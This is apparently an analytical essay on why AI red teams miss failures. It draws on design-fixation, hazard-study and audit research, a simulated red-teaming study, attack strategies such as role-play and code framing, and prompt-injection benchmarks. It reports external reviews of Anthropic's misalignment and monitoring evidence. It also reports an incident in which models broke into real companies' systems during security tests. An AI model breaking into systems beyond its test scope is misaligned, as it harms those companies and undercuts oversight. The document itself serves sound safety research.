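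The students who had seen the examples borrowed from them. Balls appeared in 31% of their toys, compared with 11% for the students who saw none, and tails in 37% of their creatures, compared with 15%. Averaged over the three features, the rates were 35% and 22% for toys, and 24% and 11% for creatures. Some features hardly spread, such as electronics, which appeared in about a third of the toys in both groups.

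Both groups produced about three designs per person for each task, so the number of designs alone would not have shown the effect of the examples. A red team's report would also not show such an effect if it gave the number of failures but not their kinds.

The effect did not shrink significantly when students spent 23 minutes on something else between seeing the examples and starting to draw. In a further experiment, Smith and colleagues told some students to make their ideas very different from the examples, and these students borrowed just as much. Students told to follow the examples borrowed more, so students were paying attention to the instructions. They apparently could not tell how much the examples had influenced them.

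This evidence has limits. Students who had just seen the examples still left the ball out of more than two thirds of their toys. Later researchers who reused the toy task found that people borrowed features from examples, but that judges rated their toys as more novel. A known failure may well show where a system is weak, whereas seeing a toy with a ball doesn't help a designer find the next good toy. Copying an attack that worked last month can be the quickest way to find ten more failures, or to check that a repair has held. It becomes a problem when people treat those ten failures as a survey of everything that could go wrong.

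### What is known about bias in hazard teams

Paul Baybutt, whose firm Primatech trains and advises hazard teams, has probably done the most to bring these ideas into industrial safety. Baybutt's slides cover the decisions a team makes, such as which deviations to examine and which causes to take seriously, and how each could go wrong. Baybutt advises facilitators to hold back until the team has given its views, because a facilitator who speaks first may anchor everyone else. Availability limits experienced members to the examples they have, while novices may have none to draw on.

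Baybutt also suggests that teams dismiss the possibility of several things failing at once because they cannot easily think of a case. Slovic and colleagues mention one such case at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, where one fire damaged all five emergency core cooling systems because their control cables ran too close together.

The slides also describe satisficing, the habit of settling for an answer that is good enough. A team that has found one good reason for a decision stops looking for more. Baybutt blames time pressure, the difficulty of concentrating for long periods, and the fact that many people find the work boring and repetitive. This seems plausible given reports of six-hour nodes, and satisficing would leave gaps even in the work of a team that could easily imagine failures.

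The slides' claims are based on argument and professional experience. The slides don't measure how often any bias occurs in a hazard study, or how many hazards teams miss because of it. Their suggestions are plausible interpretations of laboratory results by someone who has seen many teams at work, but without such measurements we can't tell whether anchoring matters more than, say, an out-of-date drawing.

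Finding a bias in a real accident is also difficult. PrimaTech's *Can Cognitive Biases Cause Process Safety Incidents?* discusses an explosion that injured two contract workers at a Shell plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, in June 2014. Analysts had studied the plant for dangerous chemical reactions but missed the one that caused the explosion. They relied on a general belief that this reaction could not happen, which nobody had checked by experiment. Laboratory tests after the explosion found two heat-producing reactions.

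PrimaTech treats the words "generally believed" in the description of the accident as a sign of cognitive bias, and suggests four possible biases, including deference to authority and fixed assumptions that people no longer notice. The accident is poor evidence for any one of them, because all four explain it equally well. The wording may not indicate bias at all, since engineers hold many general beliefs that they never test, and most of these are true. The same words would fit a team that had judged sensibly on the evidence it had, or one that had wanted a laboratory test but couldn't pay for it.

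The clinic study comes closer to a measurement. Both groups listed few dangers beyond what their diagram showed, which looks very much like omission neglect. But the study had no group without the diagram, so both groups might have missed the dangers of handing patients over to other services even without it.

Baybutt is also pessimistic about correcting these biases. Baybutt's slides state that even people who know about the biases cannot detect them in their own decisions, yet the first recommendation is to make the team aware of them. This is consistent only because Baybutt thinks people can spot bias in one another, so the remedy depends on who else is on the team. Smith and colleagues' results give the pessimism some support, since their students copied as much as ever after being told to be different.

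### Changing a red team's instructions

The organisers of a red-teaming exercise decide what its testers read before they start, so they directly control some possible sources of bias. After their 2026 review of 228 exercises and methods, Feffer and colleagues ran a large simulation to test the effect of changing only the instructions.

The study started with five real sets of instructions for human testers, from Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute. A language model rewrote each set for every combination of three kinds of harm (physical harm, psychological harm and harm to people's autonomy) and three levels of detail, producing 45 sets in total. The broadest version for physical harm used only that term, the middle version named loss of life, and the narrowest added one specific way of causing it.

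An AI attacker then wrote 100 attacks for each set. These did not work as first written, so an automated procedure refined them. The researchers ran them all against five target models. Of the 22,500 attacks in total, 20,812 produced usable results. Another AI model scored each reply on a ten-point scale, and a score of six or more counted as a success.

| Property of the instructions | Attack success rate |
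|---|---|
| Harm named broadly | 18.3% |
| Harm named at the middle level | 16.1% |
| Harm named narrowly | 17.3% |
| Short | 18.0% |
| Medium length | 14.9% |
| Long | 19.2% |
| With examples | 21.7% |
| Without examples | 14.4% |
| With a definition of harm | 15.1% |
| Without a definition of harm | 18.7% |

The effect of the instructions' level of detail differed by type of harm, which the averages don't show. For physical harm and harm to autonomy, success fell steadily as the instructions became narrower. For psychological harm, the success rate fell from 20.7% to 16.0% and then rose to 22.7%. Long instructions did best in the raw figures, but short ones did best once the researchers adjusted for the instructions' other properties and for the harm, the template and the target.

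Feffer and colleagues estimated how much the odds of success typically shifted when the kind of harm or the target model changed. The odds shifted by a factor of about 1.24 for harm and about 1.31 for the model. In an exercise with a 17% success rate, a typical change of harm would raise the rate to about 20%, and a typical change of model would raise it to about 21%. The researchers conclude that the choice of what to look for matters nearly as much as the choice of what to test. Both estimates are rough because they rest on only three harms and five models.

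The comparison is useful, but it isn't strictly evidence of framing, because looking for physical harm is a different task from looking for psychological harm, and models are better defended against some harms than others. Attacks on GLM-5.2, one of the targets, succeeded 13.9% of the time when the instructions named physical harm broadly, but only about 5% of the time when they named loss of life. The researchers think the narrower wording triggered the model's refusals. If so, the drop comes from the target's defences and is weak evidence about the attacker's imagination.

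Examples and definitions are closer to true framing, since they can change how a task looks without changing the task itself. But the researchers did not add or remove them at random. Each of the five templates either had examples in every rewriting or never had them, and the same was true of definitions. Judging from the averages, two of the five templates seem to have had examples, and two seem to have had definitions. So the 7-point advantage for examples comes from comparing two organisations' instructions with three others', and those instructions also differed in many other ways. The researchers adjusted for these differences as well as they could and acknowledge that the differences may still explain part of the result.

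The attackers were also AI models, and language models are notoriously sensitive to wording, even to formatting that carries no meaning. Feffer and colleagues say that instructions were almost certain to have some effect, and that the interesting question was how large the effect was and why it occurred. They found the same main patterns when they repeated the experiment with a stronger AI model as the attacker. This makes it less likely that the results were a quirk of one weak attacker, but it adds no evidence about human attackers.

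Some of the effects may well carry over to human testers. The toy experiment suggests that people, like models, will imitate an example they are given. The effect of definitions seems much less likely to carry over. The researchers suggest that a formal definition of harm may have triggered safety refusals, and a human tester would not refuse to continue after reading one. A clear definition might even help people, since Ganguli's reviewers disagreed badly about which attacks had succeeded.

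Even in the simulation, the four instruction properties in the table explained only about 6% of the variation in whether an attack succeeded. Adding the harm, the template and the target model raised this to about 10%. Low figures are normal for single yes-or-no outcomes, which are always noisy, but they are still a reason not to expect too much from rewriting the instructions.

This study's main limitation as evidence about blind spots is that a success rate does not measure how widely the attackers searched. For example, two teams might each make 100 attempts. The team with examples might succeed 22 times, always with variations on the same trick, while the team without examples succeeds 14 times and finds six unrelated failures. These figures would be fairly close to the table's averages, but the second team would have learned far more about the system.

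The published success rates don't show whether this happened. Feffer and colleagues say that narrower instructions reduced the breadth of productive search, but they infer breadth from falling success. Their claim that coverage is largely a design decision therefore goes further than their measurements. Their claim that an exercise cannot certify the absence of harms that nobody was asked to look for is better supported, because it would be true whatever the simulation had found.

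They are also right that organisations should publish their instructions with their results. Readers of the Singapore report can allow for its scoring rule only because IMDA included the rule.

### Copying among human red teamers

Human exercises offer some indirect evidence on copying. The crowdworkers who reused a template in Ganguli's exercise did so to save effort, not because they couldn't think of anything else. In both that exercise and the Singapore one, the testers all worked from much the same guidance, so there is no way to tell what they would have tried without it.

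Ganguli's crowd workers never tried role-play attacks, but one sample conversation in which the assistant played a malevolent character would probably have produced hundreds of them. Examples can prompt testers to try one class of failure as well as draw their attention away from others, and the balance may depend on how similar the examples are. In their toy experiment, Smith and colleagues deliberately gave all the examples the same three features. A red team whose examples all come from the last incident is in a similar position. A mixed set might narrow the team's search less, although this is a guess based on that experiment.

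*Summon a Demon and Bind it* (2023) catalogues strategies described in interviews by people who attack language models. These include changing the language or style of a request and writing it as computer code. Together the interviewees knew a wide range of approaches, so human testers as a group are hardly stuck on one idea. But the study did not set out to measure how much any one tester repeated what others had done. Its researchers also expected many of the strategies to be out of date by publication. A team that relies on such a catalogue may spend much of its effort on attacks that developers have already had time to defend against.

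Researchers studying automated attackers have begun to measure the variety of attacks separately from their success. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) follows up a report by Bullwinkel and colleagues that an attacking model's attempts became less varied as it trained against a defending model. An attacker that keeps repeating similar attacks may give the defender only a narrow range of failures to learn from. People learn differently from these models, but they also respond to rewards, and a contest that rewards each success encourages them to repeat whatever worked last. The Singapore organisers presumably offered bonus points for variety to counter this.

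## Team composition, independence and rotation

An organisation can change who its testers are as well as how it instructs them to search. The usual advice is to recruit a diverse team. Diversity covers at least four things: subject expertise, experience of the setting where people will use the system, demographic background, and independence from the developer. A team can have plenty of one and none of the others, and they don't all help with the same part of the work.

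### Four things that "diversity" can mean

Subject expertise is knowledge of a field the system deals with, such as medicine or law. Suppose the appliance shop adds a data protection lawyer to its six testers. The lawyer might never think of trying a shared account, but if the assistant read out an address, the lawyer would probably ask whose it was. Expertise can also suggest what to try. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* cites a healthcare exercise in which medical professionals found critical clinical risks that technical teams overlooked.

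People with experience of the setting know how such a system is used. Someone who has spent years answering the shop's telephones knows that couples share accounts, that some separate, and that the one who moved out may still have a fridge on order. This person might well test a shared account on the first day, even without knowing any law.

Demographic background, such as gender, ethnicity, age or religion, matters to a search mainly because it tends to go with certain experiences. More women than men have had to hide from a violent partner, but most women have not, so recruiting three women would make it more likely, but not certain, that the shop got a tester who thought of that danger. Hiring someone who works at a refuge would be more direct. The link between background and experience is much closer for stereotypes, since most members of a group will have met the common ones about it.

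Independence means that a tester's pay, promotion and freedom to publish do not depend on the developer. It gives testers less reason to drop an awkward finding or accept a manager's word that a behaviour is intended, but it does not add to what they know. A consultancy staffed by engineers just like the developer's own could be entirely independent and still overlook failures involving shared accounts.

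Professional training can also affect what red teamers think their job is. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues found that practitioners' disciplines shaped whether they treated red teaming as open exploration or as classifying outputs. A team drawn from one discipline may adopt one view of the task without realizing there are others.

### Who takes part in a hazard study

Most of what the process industries say about team composition is advice. The Department of Energy, Mines, Industry Regulation and Safety's *Human factors in the HAZOP process*, written for companies in Western Australia, recommends a team of designers, engineers, safety professionals and operations staff. It warns of authority bias, which is trusting a senior person's opinion whatever its content, and of groupthink, which is agreeing with the group to avoid conflict. The facilitator should therefore be as impartial as reasonably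 possible, and people should feel comfortable speaking up in front of them. The advice is sensible, but the guidance gives no figures for how many more hazards a team misses when a senior engineer dominates the meeting.

*Assessing the completeness of safeguard identification in hazards and operability (HAZOP) studies* (2025) compared the safeguards on engineering drawings with those on the teams' worksheets in sixteen HAZOPs of similar Indonesian oil and gas facilities. The completeness of the worksheets varied significantly with the facilitator's experience and with how consistently the team applied the method. The drawings provide a known total to measure against, which is rare in this field. However, a team that lists every safeguard on the drawings may still miss hazards, and sixteen studies are too few to separate the effect of the facilitator's experience from the effects of other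 practices at well-run companies.

The best evidence on operators comes from *Results Matter*, though MacGregor, an engineer, was trying to show something else. The paper compares three HAZOPs of oil and gas facilities with second reviews that used another method, process flow failure modes. In this method, reviewers follow material through the plant and consider what happens when each component fails or an operator makes a mistake. The facilitator lists most of the causes before any meeting. For two of the facilities, the second review was only this list, made from the drawings.

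With repeated entries left out, the lists made from the drawings had 93 causes of trouble at a heavy oil facility and 119 at a gas well, while the HAZOP teams' lists had 58 and 67. But the HAZOP teams had thought of a few things that the drawings could not show, however long anyone studied them. At the heavy oil facility, these were where the equipment stood, how often operators sent cleaning devices through the pipeline, and some special maintenance problems. At the gas well, they included hail and forest fires. MacGregor says that, with a few exceptions, only people who operated or maintained the plant could have supplied these items.

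Operators who are in the room may also keep quiet. MacGregor suggests that an operator may not point out that a drawing shows a valve in the wrong position because they are unsure, think other safeguards make the error unimportant, or have lost track of which valve the team is discussing. A red team could miss what a call-centre worker knows in the same way if engineers run the planning meeting in their own jargon.

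### A second review by other people

MacGregor's third facility was a delayed coking unit, the part of a refinery that heats thick oil until it breaks down into lighter products and solid coke. It got a complete second review with a team meeting. Only one person, an operator, sat on both teams, and the second team did not see the HAZOP results until its own review was mostly complete.

For the same equipment, the first team listed 688 causes and the second 1,470. MacGregor struck out the causes that were essentially the same on both lists, which left 95 on the first and 1,024 on the second. The first team had therefore found about 30% of the second team's causes, while the second had found all but 95 of the first team's. The first team had not considered fires from pools or jets of burning liquid, and had missed some pumps that could put too much pressure on equipment downstream.

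This is the largest gap between two hazard teams in any of the comparisons so far, but it is hard to say how much of it came from the change of people. The method changed as well, and MacGregor is an advocate of the second method. Causes are also not the same as hazards, since ten different faults may all burst the same vessel. The number of recommendations grew much less, from 93 to 125, although the company had already carried out some of the earlier ones by then. (MacGregor goes on to estimate that one facilitator's HAZOPs leave about 32 potentially serious incidents undetected each year, but the estimate depends on two guesses of 10%.)

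Some of the benefit of a second team may be that its members are fresh. In the first two parts of the heavy oil facility, the HAZOP team listed 38 causes and the other review listed 37. In the last two parts, the HAZOP team listed 20 and the other review listed 56. MacGregor thinks the HAZOP team was getting tired, running out of time, or both.

### Thinking alone before talking

Meetings can also reduce the number of different ideas a team produces. In *Does Group Participation When Using Brainstorming Facilitate or Inhibit Creative Thinking?* (1958), Donald Taylor, Paul Berry and Clifford Block had Yale students list ideas, either alone or in groups of four. They then combined the lists of students who had worked alone, four at a time, and removed the duplicates. These pooled lists contained nearly twice as many different ideas as the groups' lists.

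In *Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups*, Diehl and Stroebe (1987) tested three explanations for this loss: people in groups leave the work to others, fear being judged, or have to wait their turn to speak. Waiting mattered most. In one experiment, people sat in separate rooms, and those who could speak only while nobody else was speaking produced far fewer ideas than those who could speak at any time.

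These students were listing ideas on problems that anyone could think about, so they had little need of one another's knowledge. Members of a hazard team do need it, because an operator's remark about a valve may be what lets an engineer see the danger. The experiments are a reason to have people write their own lists before they meet, but not a reason to abolish the meeting. The Western Australian guidance also suggests that teams leave room for ideas that members have between sessions, since some people think creatively only when they have time to reflect.

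Many AI red teamers already work alone, as Ganguli's crowdworkers did, so for them the advice applies mainly to planning. If the shop's six testers each spend half an hour listing what they want to try before anyone speaks, the quietest of them is more likely to get shared accounts into the plan.

### Matching testers to the people at risk

*STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people are better at finding and judging hateful or stereotyped answers about their own group. The work took place at Google in January 2024, so the model is long out of date, but the design is still unusually informative. The researchers collected 8,360 conversations from 225 red teamers. A computer assembled each tester's instructions from up to five parts, including which rule to get the model to break and how aggressive to be. For hate speech and stereotypes, the instructions also named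 a demographic group to target. Members of that group carried out half of these attacks, and other people carried out the rest.

The two sets of attackers did not differ significantly in how often they succeeded. This is evidence against the idea that members of a group are much better at attacks involving that group, at least with these instructions. But the instructions already specified which group to target and which rule to break. If background mostly affects which harms a person thinks to look for, this design would have hidden most of its effect.

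Background did affect what people recognised. Annotators from the targeted group judged that the model had broken the rule in 45% of conversations. For other annotators, the paper gives 30% in the text and 39% in a table. The same table gives 41% for hate speech and 41% for stereotypes, so the combined figure seems more likely to be about 41%, and the real gap may be only about four percentage points. Most of the gap came from hate speech, where the figures were 50% for annotators from the targeted group and 41% for others. For stereotypes they were 44% and 41%, a difference that could easily be chance.

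The kinds of disagreement are perhaps more useful than the totals. Members of the targeted group more often objected when the model only alluded to the group or repeated a flattering stereotype. Outsiders more often objected when the model failed to challenge a user's prejudiced remark. They were also more likely to consider a conversation harmless if the model refused or added a disclaimer. A team of only members or only outsiders would have missed some of the problems the others reported.

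Weidinger and colleagues also used subject experts. Doctors and other medical professionals judged the medical conversations, and fact-checkers judged those about public affairs. When two annotators differed by at least two steps on a four-step scale, a third read both sets of reasons and gave a verdict. Overall agreement was still only 0.50, about the same as among Ganguli's reviewers. Annotators disagreed partly because they read the rules differently, for instance on whether a story with a bigoted character breaks them.

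Recruiting by background has practical limits. The researchers could not recruit as many non-binary people, Asian men or Hispanic men as they wanted. They tested only in English, and only for combinations of race and gender, because longer instructions would have overloaded the testers. They also suspect that such detailed instructions would make it harder for specialists to use their expertise.

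### What lived experience adds, and what it costs

All twenty people in the Korean study had a connection to the stereotype they tested, because they were students or graduates of universities outside Seoul. Koreans have a derogatory name for these universities, and their graduates face prejudice in hiring, friendship and marriage. Each participant chose a chatbot and tried to make it express that prejudice.

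Many participants based their prompts on their own experiences. One, a private tutor, had heard from older students that parents in a certain area wanted tutors only from prestigious universities. The tutor asked the model to play a parent interviewing such a tutor and then gossiping to a friend. Participants also used their own discomfort as a guide, pressing further when a reply felt like something they had heard before. Their attacks averaged nearly seven turns, and one lasted 26.

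This supports the claim that experience supplies ideas, but it can't show that outsiders would have done worse, because the study had no outsiders. The participants also rated the replies themselves, so a high success rate may partly reflect a better ability to recognize successful attacks, or just a lower threshold for counting them. Despite their experience, they still tended to reuse what worked. For example, five of one participant's eight attacks used role-play, with the model cast as an interviewer, a blind date and so on. Role-play was one of the strategies suggested on a card that the researchers had handed out.

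People may persuade themselves not to report a failure that concerns their own group. Many participants were uncomfortable when the model backed up a stereotype with statistics, but they classed the reply as safe because they felt obliged to be objective. An annotator with no personal stake might have found it easier to object.

Participants rated their distress before and after the work, and it rose by slightly more than one standard deviation, which is large by the usual conventions. They also became more conscious of stigma and regarded their own group less highly, though their personal self-esteem did not change measurably. Five of the twenty reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support. Some said the model's outputs seemed to express what everyone secretly thought. These reactions occurred even though the researchers had screened out seven applicants at risk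 of trauma and a trained observer had watched for signs of distress.

Yet most participants said they would do it again, and fourteen found the session too short. The study had no control group or follow-up, so it doesn't show whether the distress lasted, or whether anyone reading such material for 45 minutes would feel the same. The paper proposes teaching participants beforehand how models come to produce such replies, and recording good replies as results too. Recording good replies might make the work less demoralising, and would leave a record of what the team tried without success.

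### Pressure from inside

Knowledge and experience help a tester little if their employer doesn't want to hear about failures. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or closely related work. The interviewees' average age was 26, more than half had less than a year's experience, and only two were women.

Several red teamers described testing as the last step before release, when a serious finding means delay. One said that by the fifth day of an exercise, the boss had hinted that the defenders should win, to avoid trouble later. Another had helped test weather-prediction software and found a way to fake disaster warnings and reach the system behind the sensors. Managers at first thought the fake warnings might be good for publicity, then ordered the team to stop.

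Both interviewees worked for outside firms that companies hire for red teaming. So a tester can be external without being independent if the client can decide how the exercise should end.

Red teams also had little standing. In one government project, six junior testers faced seventeen senior engineers who defended the system, and elsewhere the entire team consisted of four part-time interns. Junior people may defer to senior ones in any meeting, but these arrangements made it especially likely. One interviewee said that colleagues who know how the developers trained a model tend to look for faults in the areas the training covered, where the defences are best.

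Outside experts did not always correct this. A company building an AI therapy service consulted psychologists, whose questionnaires were sound in a clinic but confused or annoyed users when they came from a chatbot. The psychologists knew their subject but lacked experience of the setting. When Ren and colleagues asked testers whom they were trying to protect, the answers were vague and inconsistent, ranging from teenagers to the platform's own customers. Few testers had any research on users.

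The psychological strain of the work affected who did it. Most of the companies offered no formal psychological support. At one of them, male testers who were uncomfortable reviewing AI-generated pornography moved to other tasks or left. Managers passed the work to women, whom they thought less likely to quit, so the team's make-up had nothing to do with what the system needed.

Seventeen people gave these accounts of their own workplaces, and the researchers found some of the participants through others, so the accounts can't show how common such pressure is.

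### Rotation

Rotation means replacing testers, or moving them to another system, after a set time. It is meant to bring in people who will look where their predecessors had stopped looking and who have fewer friendships that could bias their testing.

The most relevant evidence comes from factory audits. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits of supplier factories. Auditors reported fewer violations at factories they had audited before. Audit teams also reported fewer when they had less experience or training, when all their members were men, and when the factory paid for the audit.

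Nobody knows how many violations those factories had, so the shorter lists might have been more accurate. That seems unlikely, because poorly trained teams and teams paid by the factory also produced shorter lists. A returning auditor may also find fewer violations because the factory has fixed the ones that auditor reported last time. A fair comparison therefore requires returning and new auditors at factories with similar audit histories.

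Moving people between systems can affect what they find. In *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, Ibanez and Toffel (2020) studied thousands of food-safety inspections and found that inspectors cited more violations after visiting a place that did badly, and fewer after more hours of inspecting that day. A red teamer who has just come from a badly defended system might likewise search the next one harder, which would make the two results difficult to compare. The drop in citations over the day, like the tiredness of MacGregor's HAZOP team, is also a reason not to leave the most important part of a system until last.

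The main argument against rotation is that testers take their knowledge with them when they leave. The Korean participants struggled at first, with stalled conversations and failed prompts, but improved markedly after their first success. A red team that replaced all its testers every week would go through those early difficulties each time. In the Indonesian HAZOPs, teams also tended to identify safeguards more completely when they revisited a facility's study in later years. Returning staff could explain this, but better records from the earlier study could explain it equally well.

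Neither STAR nor the Korean study compared new testers with returning ones, so the case for rotating AI red teams rests on evidence from factory and restaurant inspections, which may not fully apply. An auditor works through a known list of requirements, and a returning one may skip items out of familiarity or kindness. A red teamer's list is open-ended, so familiarity could do more harm than in auditing, by fixing ideas about where failures are, or more good, because it takes time to learn how a complicated system behaves. A test would be fairly easy to run by giving a new team and a returning one the same system, instructions and hours, then comparing the kinds of failure they report.

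Until someone does that, replacing part of a team at a time seems safest. MacGregor's third facility had nearly this arrangement by accident, with one operator who had been through the first review and colleagues who had not.

### Outside testers and public competitions

A public competition brings in many people who are independent of the developer, but the organisers still heavily influence what they examine. Weidinger and colleagues sampled their own conversations, Ganguli's dataset at Anthropic and a public event at the DEF CON hacker convention. They added real conversations in which users had flagged a chatbot's bad behaviour, and used software to sort everything into twenty themes. Some themes were far more common in some sources than in others.

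| Theme | Anthropic's crowdworkers | DEF CON event | STAR | Flagged by users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with malicious acts | 797 | 35 | 39 | 13 |
| Passwords and account security | 9 | 476 | 10 | 83 |
| Personal and financial data | 122 | 494 | 7 | 24 |
| Gender and race bias, women | 140 | 45 | 1,013 | 65 |
| Advice and recommendations | 20 | 16 | 52 | 954 |
| Software and image analysis | 1 | 11 | 0 | 426 |
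| All twenty themes | 3,767 | 3,883 | 3,976 | 3,165 |

The convention's visitors concentrated on secrets and personal data, which the crowdworkers and the STAR testers seldom or never made their main subject. Bringing in different people with a different task therefore widened the coverage. But advice and recommendations made up 30% of what users flagged and under 1% of the three red-teaming samples combined. Many of those complaints were presumably about answers that were merely useless, which no red team was looking for, and the sorting may also reflect differences in style between the models. Even so, three very different groups of testers all spent little time on a subject that ordinary users often flagged.

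Competitions usually give entrants a finished system and a text box. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) argues that this is too narrow a role for the public, who could also help decide what counts as a harm. However many people take part, entrants who see only the model's replies can't tell whether the model lacks a fault or a filter caught it, or whether the developer's monitoring would have noticed their attack.

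### What outsiders are allowed to see

An October 2026 review shows how much access can matter. Anthropic had written a report arguing that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. It published one version and gave a fuller one to METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed on balance that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They had less faith in the company's safeguards and alignment training. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

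An equally skilled and independent reader of the public version would have had a higher opinion of the monitoring, because neither expertise nor a fresh viewpoint could have made up for the missing examples.

METR's own access was also limited. Jurkovic and colleagues relied solely on the internal report, so they judged Anthropic's account of its evidence and did not test its models. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it. It did neither, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions during the company's checks. Still, reviewers might soften their wording in advance to avoid a veto, and readers can't tell whether that happened here.

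The terms were better a few weeks later for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. Anthropic supplied a private version of the report and extensive other unpublished data. It could remove only non-public information, and METR could say whether it had done so and whether any finding depended on the removed material. The reviewers again agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low, but they thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

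Outside review can also change the document under review. In March, METR (2026) published two versions of a review, one for Anthropic's original report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6 and one for a revised report the company had since sent. In May it again published an original and an updated review, this time of a report on automated research. Such arrangements extend beyond Anthropic, since METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a pilot assessment in which Google, Meta and OpenAI also took part.

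Sometimes preparing to show records to outsiders is enough to turn up a failure. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 test records, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real companies' systems during security tests, because a set-up mistake had connected them to the internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff gathering records to share with METR in August found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth break-in, from January. The company then searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious. Anthropic's staff found the fourth incident themselves and needed no new idea to do so, but preparing records for METR gave them a reason to check which ones the first search had covered.

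## Kinds of AI failure that human red teams are likely to miss

Teams that look for hazards in factories and hospitals keep leaving out the same kinds. If AI red teams work under similar conditions, it should be possible to predict what they leave out before an accident happens. Such predictions would be useful because developers rarely publish the failures their own testers overlooked.

### The argument from other industries

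Someone who knows how an AI red team works can make a reasonable guess at what it will miss if two things are true. The first is that competent searches for hazards miss certain classes of failure for lasting reasons, not by chance. The second is that AI red teams share the conditions that cause those misses.

The industrial evidence that teams systematically miss some hazards is reasonably good, though it comes from a handful of comparisons. The Danish HAZOP team missed operators' mistakes and the London clinic's groups missed handovers to family doctors, because each team had divided its work into parts that didn't cover the hazard.

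This mechanism carries over to AI, but the list of missed hazards does not. HAZOP teams usually concentrate on normal operation and neglect start-up and shutdown. Red teams concentrate on attacks, so they should tend to neglect normal operation.

Red teams often divide their work by type of harmful output, and they rarely define those types themselves. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming and found that 53 reused an existing classification of risks, while only four proposed a new one. The practitioners Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed rarely questioned the categories in datasets they borrowed.

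Red teams also tend to define what they test too narrowly. Majumdar and colleagues criticize them for concentrating on individual models and neglecting how those models interact with users and other software. The testers also often have similar backgrounds. None of the 22 practitioners had red-teamed with an expert from outside computer science, although a few had worked with such experts on other projects.

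*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (Gaikwad, 2026) draws a similar conclusion from cryptography and medicine. For about two decades, academic cryptographers judged systems mainly by their mathematics. In 1993, Ross Anderson surveyed fraud against cash machines and found that thieves had hardly ever broken the mathematics and had instead exploited faulty implementations, deployment mistakes and human procedures. In medicine, manufacturers calibrated pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen, mostly on light-skinned people. The devices had been in clinical use for decades when researchers found that they missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white ones.

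In both fields, the tests were sound for the attacks or patients they covered. Gaikwad argues that a list of harms has the same weakness, because searching harder within the list, by hand or by machine, will not reveal a missing entry.

Gaikwad picked examples in which insiders failed, but a fair test would also count the fields in which insiders noticed their own gaps. Gaikwad does name results that would refute the argument. One would be if an automated attacker working from an English-centred list found harms specific to other countries as often as evaluators from those countries do. Another would be evidence that missed harms are spread randomly across languages and jurisdictions.

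### Quick feedback and many trials

One objection is that red teams can try things out, so they learn from mistakes much faster than HAZOP teams do. Their wrong assumptions should therefore not last long, and they may not repeat the omissions found in industry.

This is partly right, as the Singapore organisers' discovery about flattering questions shows. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) describes how Microsoft's red team explores unfamiliar abilities, such as persuasion, and helps define new categories of harm, which a fixed benchmark can't do.

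However, testers get feedback only on what they try. The appliance shop's testers could send ten thousand messages from accounts with a single holder without discovering that the assistant leaks addresses between people who share an account. The clean results would probably make them more confident. A reply also doesn't show what the assistant would do forty messages later, or what a customer would do after reading it.

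Quick feedback should most help red teams find failures close to what they are already trying, especially if the organisers let testers explore freely. It should help least with failures that need something the usual test session lacks, such as another kind of account, another language or another month.

### What incident databases add

If this is correct, many of the failures that harm people should lie outside the scope of common tests. Several groups have studied this using databases of publicly reported incidents, but they compared the incidents with benchmarks or published evaluations, not with a particular red team's findings.

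*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct comparison. It collects 487 records of events involving AI agents and sorts them by how each was discovered.

| How the event came to light | Records | Records with real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in the wild | 110 | 92 |
| Failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Vulnerability disclosed responsibly | 199 | 2 |
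| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

The researchers then examined InjecAgent, a benchmark of 1,054 cases in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. Every case involves an attacker, so the benchmark covers none of the 92 failures that happened without one. By their mapping, it also covers only three of the registry's twelve kinds of system.

The table does not show that failures without an attacker are especially harmful. A researcher can disclose a vulnerability before anyone suffers from it, whereas a failure with no attacker usually becomes public because it has hurt somebody. InjecAgent's designers also set out to test a single type of attack, so they did not overlook the rest. The comparison does establish that failures without attackers are common enough to matter, and that a perfect score on a benchmark like this one gives no information about them. (Kumar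 and colleagues work for a company that sells security products for agents, which they disclose as a conflict of interest.)

Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, analysed 499 incidents, some of which had several causes. They attributed 198 to malicious use, 56 to systems presenting false statements as fact, and only 19 to vulnerability to adversarial prompts, which many red teams spend their time looking for. The last figure may be low because red teams found most such weaknesses before release, or because people who get past a model's safeguards don't advertise it.

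*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) assigns one main cause to each of 1,331 incidents involving children. It attributes 779 to human, organisational and deployment failures, 297 to misuse, 196 to the model's behaviour and 59 to the handling of private data. It concludes that testing models cannot by itself anticipate the harms people most often report for children.

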